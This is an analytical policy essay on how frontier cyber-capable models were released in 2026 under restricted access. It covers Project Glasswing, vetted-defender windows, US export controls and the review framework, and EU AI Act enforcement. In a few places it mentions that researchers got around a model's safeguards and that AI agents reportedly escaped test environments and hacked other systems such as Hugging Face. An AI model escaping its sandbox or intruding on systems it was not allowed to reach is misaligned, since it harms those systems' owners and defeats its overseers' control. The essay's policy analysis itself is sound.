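Commey suggests two ways for hospitals, power companies and others to prepare for such refusals. They could keep a vetted model, published or not, on their own machines. Or the provider could offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified. The provider would authorise them for one incident, give them an isolated workspace, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and afterwards review what they did.

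Vetting relies more on judging the person who makes a request than on judging the request itself. The developer checks who applicants are and what work they do, then relaxes the safeguards for those it accepts. This works only if accounts are secure, since anyone who takes over a trusted account gets its owner's access. The developer also needs enough staff to consider applications quickly, or many honest applicants will go without access.

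### Project Glasswing

The largest test of these arrangements began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. It opened the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners used the model through hosted services. hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, a guide to the model's safety documentation, notes that classifiers monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block their requests.

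The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The update gives no total for flaws fixed.

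Anthropic also did its own scanning of open-source software, and the figures for fixes from that work are public. Openwall (2026) recorded the numbers shown on the company's dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November numbers.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
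| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Human review was also a bottleneck before reports went out. By November the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without an independent check.

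In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unfixed, but Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. The security firm VulnCheck questioned, with some justification, whether the flaws were as severe as Claude rated them. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that 91 per cent were real but only 62 per cent deserved such a rating.

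### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare and communications. The company estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

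A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against hacking, and vetted defenders could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with key safeguards removed.

In August Anthropic began giving more customers results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. A business could have Mythos 5 scan its own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but it couldn't ask the model to write an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Receiving only results suits defenders who just need a fix, but it is less useful to someone investigating a new kind of attack, who can't say in advance what output they will need.

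On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader verification programme with three levels of access. Any security team can apply to join. The latest restricted model is Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview cost once the free credits ran out.

### Did older open models match Mythos?

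The R Street Institute argues that the restriction failed within weeks because the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open-weight models, but the firms' accounts support a narrower claim.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two closed-weight models that anyone could pay to use. Both found the same flaws as Mythos in two programs, and Claude also found the flaw Mythos had found in OpenBSD. In two other programs, including FFmpeg, they only partly reproduced Mythos's findings. Vidoc chose which files the models searched and didn't try to reproduce Anthropic's full attack on the FreeBSD operating system.

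Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Aisle tested eight models, most of them open, and that all eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. But Aisle had already picked out the faulty function, a short section of the program, and told the models how it was used. When Aisle later showed six models the repaired code, only one correctly called it safe every time. Fort says the tests don't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw on their own.

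Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much that help mattered by giving five models whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight attempts per model at each flaw. The models named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 attempts, and they never described the flaw completely. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Semgrep used a simple prompt, and Vidoc got better results by having a model divide each file into sections first, so some of the difference comes from the method. All three firms sell security tools.

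R Street also cites Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that coordinates several models. In *Sakana Fugu*, the company claims that the system matches Mythos Preview on engineering, science and reasoning tests, though these results are weak evidence of hacking ability. The company planned to add open models later.

Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* gives better evidence for R Street's view. Aisle searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and discovered three more flaws. However, Aisle uses various models, so the result doesn't show that open ones would have been enough. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also argues that Mythos may not have been far ahead at finding flaws, since Glasswing paid for much more searching than usual. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program.

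But Epoch concludes that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into working attacks. In July the open model Kimi K3 still couldn't use any of 41 known Chrome flaws to gain full control. So the restriction probably did little to keep attackers from finding flaws, but more to keep them from exploiting them.

### The chance that a window works

In a defender-first window, Commey points out, having the model protects nobody until the selected defenders have finished putting protection in place. For the window to give them a useful head start, they must do this before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders and adversaries each finish at a constant rate, independently of each other:

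**chance of success = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))**

Here d is the defenders' deployment rate, a is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and w is the length of the window in years. The first part is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if there is no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Take these assumptions, which are illustrative:

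- d = 2 a year, so a typical defender needs six months on average
- a = 0.95 a year, Commey's baseline, so an adversary needs a little over a year on average
- w = 0.5, a window of six months

The first part is 2 ÷ 2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 0.77. Multiplying them gives a chance of success of about 52 per cent. The adversary has a 25 per cent chance of finishing first, and there is a 23 per cent chance that neither finishes before the window closes.

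| Change to the example | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Window twice as long | 64% |
| Adversaries twice as fast | 44% |
| Defenders twice as fast | 74% |
| Defenders half as fast | 32% |

Helping defenders work twice as fast improves their chances more than doubling the window does. At the original rates, they would succeed only 68 per cent of the time even if the window never closed.

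The Glasswing figures suggest that 2 a year is too optimistic for open-source software. Even if every fix recorded by November was for a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only 39 per cent of those flaws after more than five months, whereas a rate of 2 a year would have produced about 59 per cent. The real rate may be closer to 1, the last row of the table. The estimate is rough because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of the reports were wrong. But a fix protects users only after they install it, which takes longer still. Companies that repair their own code, as Mozilla did, can be much faster.

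The formula also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders and fixes that don't work. Both would lower the chance of success.

### Who gets in and who chooses

Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The gap is less serious than it looks, because a fix to widely used software also protects people outside the programme. But such a fix doesn't help an organisation whose weak point is software it wrote itself, or an old system that nobody updates. Small organisations and those in poorer countries are probably the most likely to have these weaknesses.

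Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, with some involvement from the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company wouldn't name the organisations it added in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Naming members might make them targets, but outsiders can't judge whether a selection is fair without knowing who was chosen.

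Selection also affects competition. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products to other organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent and data. OpenAI runs its own trusted-access programme, so a security company that one developer rejects can try the other.

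Commey notes that a developer may prefer more restriction than is good for the public because restricted access can also be profitable. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Until one does, a developer could at least publish its criteria, report how many applicants it rejects and let those applicants appeal.

### Ending a window

A fixed end date prevents repeated postponement, and deadlines seem to work well for single flaws. But they work by putting pressure on a company that can move faster. Releasing a capable model puts pressure on thousands of maintainers at once, and a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports may be unable to respond.

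Commey would instead tie the end of the window to results, such as tested fixes, protected systems, coverage of the open-source software that others depend on, and support for organisations that couldn't manage alone. But this work is never completely finished, so a developer that profits from restricted access could always find a reason to extend the window.

Combining the two seems better. The developer would publish its targets at the start, along with a date for an independent check. If defenders had missed the targets, the developer could extend the window once, but it would have to explain why and pay for more people to review and fix flaws. The additional people would address the cause of the delay, which a longer window alone would not.

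A rival can also end the window early by publishing a comparable model. The developer should then quickly open hosted access to many more defenders, which is easier if it has already checked their applications.

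## How the United States reviewed and restricted models in 2026

When Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, it largely decided for itself who got access. By late June the Trump administration was approving the customers for the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Two documents from the first half of June led to this change. An executive order invited developers to let the government review their models, and an export-control letter led one developer to take two models offline.

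### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Most of its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against hacking. Agencies had to secure their own systems, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3 deals with new AI models and sets out a sequence:

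1. Officials build a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at hacking.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" that get the model early.

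Developers don't have to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not before public release as press reports usually say. The public could therefore wait much longer, depending on how long the partners have exclusive access. The order thus made a version of the defender-first window federal policy. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

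The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone alter a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible problems. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government computers holding sensitive details about the models could also attract spies.

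Commentators disagreed about how much the order changed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that section 3(c) rules out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but that the rest of the section builds the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies publish a draft rule and take comments before it takes effect.

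### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

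The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that certain exports need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers, and the department had never before used one to cut off every foreigner.

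The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Press accounts cited by Mayer Brown trace the letter to an American company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Since Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with added safeguards, anyone who got past them might have been able to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. He said its chief executive had come to Washington in April and basically said he had created "a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

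Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. That is a fair point about safeguards, since users find ways around them in every hosted model. But the danger also depends on what a model can do without its safeguards. Mythos was unusually good at turning flaws into attacks, so getting around its safeguards would have given an attacker more than a similar trick on a weaker model.

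More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to restore access, citing international competition and the need to patch vulnerable networks (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). The need to patch networks was more urgent, because the shutdown had also taken Mythos 5 away from defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

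### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The developer of a hosted model usually knows a customer's payment details and rough location, but not the customer's nationality. Business customers also build the model into their own products, and the developer may never learn who uses those products.

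The order relied on a broad definition of an export. If an American company emails a controlled blueprint to Toronto, it has exported the blueprint. If it shows the blueprint to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the law treats that as an export to Canada too, because the engineer can take the information home. This is called a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department's export bureau had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no controlled technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. The letter nevertheless treated remote access to Anthropic's models as an export, even though customers receive only the models' answers.

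Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department didn't already have that power but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to settle an argument about whether an agency has it.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about those services, but the firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The letter also appeared to control the models, whereas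 the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered only weights.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. The case was still pending when the department lifted the controls at the end of June, which left little for a court to block. The suit therefore probably did not settle whether a hosted model's answers can be exports. Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code had similarly lost force after the government relaxed its controls.

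### From 26 June to 8 July

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, and Anthropic's own foreign employees to work on it, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

So Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government mainly worried about strangers getting around Fable's safeguards, because the approved Mythos users were few and known.

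On the same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had planned an open launch but limited access at the government's request. It called the arrangement temporary and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to reactivate each model for its users. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) attributed the decision to a cyber review. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

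These delays were short, and customers could use older models in the meantime. The unpredictability probably did more damage. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that the government can suspend an American developer's main product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen.

### A licence by another name

Critics of differing politics concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a licensing system. On the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

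The June letter did not contradict the literal text of the executive order, although Conner also calls it a stark contradiction. Section 3(c) states only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. The clause therefore gives developers much less protection than it seems to, and the order states that nobody can enforce the order in court.

Conner is right about the practical effect. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but the government had just forced a rival's models offline. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up after release, according to the Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). For the leading closed developers, the arrangement works much like a licence, but without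 the published criteria and appeals that a licensing law would normally include. The appeals court in Bernstein's case had found similar faults in the encryption rules.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and designated the company a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that the June letter was a punishment. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials had a wider worry about hacking, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Just Security notes that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat and what a company must do to remove it. Conner imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He accepts that a president may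 sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants Congress to set limits on that power.

### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and went over it with companies at the White House on 4 August. It didn't publish the document, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or were briefed.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Ramkumar describes the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. The framework was likely to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything.

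During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework addresses a danger that most release rules miss, which is that a model can do harm before its release. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased. The limits would also burden developers considerably, because a company might lose much of the use of its best model for a month.

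Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. Testing a finished model shows more accurately what customers will receive, but it leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems.

Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made this distinction in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records request for the document. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials still weren't going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

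The secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, although Nvidia, which publishes open models, attended the meeting. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Nolan that even the exemption might hurt them, because customers could prefer government-approved closed models. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could volunteer for a review.

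### What applies in late 2026

The exemption for open models was in doubt from the start. Mitchell reports that officials at the 4 August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to add them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

It is unclear whether the administration went through with this. A coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework, but it had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

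In late 2026 the executive order is still the basis for federal review, participation is still officially voluntary, and the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are gone. The last reported terms exempt open models, and no change has been announced. The Commerce Department could presumably send another letter like the one in June, since no court is known to have rejected its reading of the law. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, has also begun considering rules for cryptography research.

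The administration would face more legal trouble imposing binding rules on open weights than it did with hosted models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to impose such rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

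### Reasons for exempting open models

Competition with China is the reason observers mention most for the exemption. The best open models are Chinese, and a review that applied only to American developers would delay the alternatives that Washington wants people to use. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption may reflect a wish for more American open models.

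Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) includes other explanations. Kyle Chan of Brookings said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models. It depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to submit their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to President Biden, warned that this treatment of open models could even help Chinese developers.

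Lobbying may have played a part. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the president the week before the meeting. The Treasury was one of the departments responsible for designing the framework. But the timing doesn't show that he changed anything, because the administration already favoured open models.

### Reviewing what can be withdrawn

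Under the reported terms, the government reviews the models that their developers can still withdraw and exempts those that nobody can.

| | American closed models | American open models | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary, for the most capable | Exempt | None in practice |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | No | No |
| What can the US government do after release? | Order the developer to restrict access | Prosecute misuse and press American hosts to drop the model | The same, and also restrict dealings with the developer |

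This is nearly the reverse of what irreversibility suggests, because a review before release matters most when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

The arrangement is easier to defend on grounds of capability. In July, government tests found Kimi K3 far behind the leading closed models at hacking, and the three open models tested that month were all Chinese. An American open model probably wouldn't have counted as state-of-the-art in August, so the exemption may have made little difference at first.

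An American company could avoid the review by releasing its model's weights, so the least reversible choice would also involve the least paperwork. This flaw, which the AI Diffusion Rule shared, would matter a great deal once a company had a much stronger model ready to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to publish their best weights, but a chip company like Nvidia might be happy to.

A rough calculation suggests what a 30-day review of such a model would cost. If the new weights would save users $200 million a year, as in the earlier illustration, waiting 30 days costs about $16 million. If stopping a dangerous release would prevent $5 billion of harm, the review is worth its delay when it has more than about a 1 in 300 chance of doing so. But if attackers could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good, stopping the American one might prevent only $100 million of harm, and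 the chance would have to be about 1 in 6. (All these figures are invented, apart from the 30 days.)

The argument from China is strong for an American model that only matches what people can already download, but weak for one that is well beyond that. The government could keep the exemption for models that only match and ask to test the more capable ones, including a version of each with its safeguards removed. It already runs a hacking benchmark, so it should be able to tell the two kinds apart, at least on hacking.

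Such a review would not cover Chinese models. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered trade restrictions on the developers and a public warning against using the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting rules, for example, wouldn't apply to an attacker running a downloaded copy on private hardware.

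## Institutions that could decide

In the United States in 2026, developers, the NSA and the Commerce Department each made some of the decisions about who could use the newest models, and a company that disagreed had no obvious way to appeal. The table compares six kinds of institution that could make these decisions instead, with an example of each.

| Body | What evidence does it see? | Can it stop a release? | Whom does it answer to? | Can anyone appeal? | Do its decisions expire? |
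|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic, with Mythos) | Everything about its own model, little about rivals' | Yes, but only its own | Its owners and customers | No | When it chooses |
| Security agency (NSA) | Classified tests and intelligence | Not officially | The president, and Congress partly in secret | No clear route | No fixed date |
| Technical institute (Britain's AISI) | Its own test results | No | Ministers | Little to appeal, since it only advises | Its findings go out of date |
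| Regulator (European Commission) | Whatever it demands, including weights | Yes, in the EU | The European Parliament and member states | Yes, to the EU's court | No fixed date |
| Expert board (NSABB) | What the government and authors show it | No | The officials it advises | No | It can be asked to look again |
| International body (IAEA) | Declared material and inspections | No | Member governments | Only through diplomacy | Inspections continue under treaty |

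The bodies with good evidence often lack the power to act on it. AISI and its American counterpart published their tests of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, but they had no power to delay the release. The Commerce Department had the power to take two Anthropic models offline that June, but it never published its evidence.

A security agency has good evidence and influence, but it may also want to use the dangerous capability itself. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years so it could exploit it. After somebody stole the agency's attack tool, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later, criminals used the leaked tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which shut down computers in British hospitals that hadn't installed the fix. A committee from several US government agencies decides which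 flaws to disclose, and its 2017 charter requires a yearly review of those it keeps secret. This is better than leaving the decision to the NSA, though outsiders can't check the results.

### The European Commission

The European Commission comes closest to having all the powers a regulator would need. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

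The European Commission can first demand documents from a model's developer. If those aren't enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the evaluators can ask for, including the weights, the source code and any access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were testing.

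Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act.

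A company that ignores these requests faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the EU's Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The court can also review the Commission's other decisions, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* shows.

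These safeguards are much better than those American developers had in June, but the Commission may struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission also relies on companies to report problems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models.

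The break-in may be the first real test. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

Open-weight models are harder for the Commission to control, because only the power to act before publication is much use against them. Providers must notify the Commission of models above the compute threshold, which gives it some warning of the largest models but not of efficient ones like DeepSeek-V3. A fine may also do little to deter a foreign start-up that gives its model away and has no assets in Europe.

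The Act influences what companies choose to publish. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its stronger Muse Wonder closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, points out that the Act's open-source exemption rewards this split because it excuses open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. That seems a more sensible incentive than the reported American exemption, which covers open models regardless of capability.

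### Disclosure and audits in American states

California, New York and Illinois have not given anyone the power to approve models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar plans but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a plan.

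According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits will be useful only if auditors have a specific standard to measure against, because a company with a vague plan will easily pass an audit that just checks whether it followed that plan. A yearly audit can also come months after the developer has published a model.

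These laws should still help whoever makes the decisions, because a regulator or a court could use the published plans and incident reports as evidence. But Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the companies' right to free speech, and call California an early test case.

### Monitoring before restricting

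In July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed benchmarks, and restrict access or take other measures if the risks grew. It wanted officials to measure, among other things, how long open models took to catch up with closed ones.

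That advice is no longer current, although AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking is the kind of evidence it called for. NTIA also identified its plan's main weakness, which was that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. The government still has time to act if that model is closed, but if it is open, the evidence can only help with the next one. Monitoring therefore works best when closed models reach a dangerous capability first, as Mythos did with hacking.

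### Classified or unrestricted

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, keeps most federally funded biology open and applies to other fields too. Under the directive, the government should control the results of fundamental research only by classifying them, except where a statute allows other controls. Before awarding funding, agencies are supposed to decide whether classification is needed.

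The directive followed a dispute over Soviet access to American science. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had proposed light restrictions on a few "gray areas" between classified and open research. A technology would fall into a gray area only if it was developing quickly, had direct military uses, would soon help the Soviet Union, and was available only from the United States or from other sources that guarded it equally well. The last condition is an early version of the question about substitutes. The directive left out the gray areas, perhaps because universities couldn't easily run research that was only slightly secret.

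NSDD-189 does not cover most model weights. It defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it excludes proprietary research and industrial development. A commercial model that a company trains with its own money falls outside that definition. The government can't simply classify the model's weights either, because under the present executive order it can classify only information it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear Restricted Data is the exception. The directive matters more for models from federally funded laboratories.

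Applying the same rule to every model would also prevent hosted access, which gives the public most of the benefit while the developer keeps the weights. Scientific papers have no equivalent, because people have to read a paper to use it.

Two parts of the directive are still worth copying. Research is open unless the government formally restricts it, so officials can't rely on hints that something is "sensitive". They also have to decide early, while a researcher can still choose a different project. A rule for model weights could keep both requirements and add hosted and vetted access as formal categories.

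### Are weights speech?

In the United States, any body that could forbid publication would face a First Amendment lawsuit. The outcome would depend heavily on whether judges consider model weights expressive or merely functional, a question that *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines.

Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, treats weights mainly as instructions to a machine. An opposing Lawfare article argues that courts should apply strict scrutiny to rules on language models, which developers train on huge amounts of human speech. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

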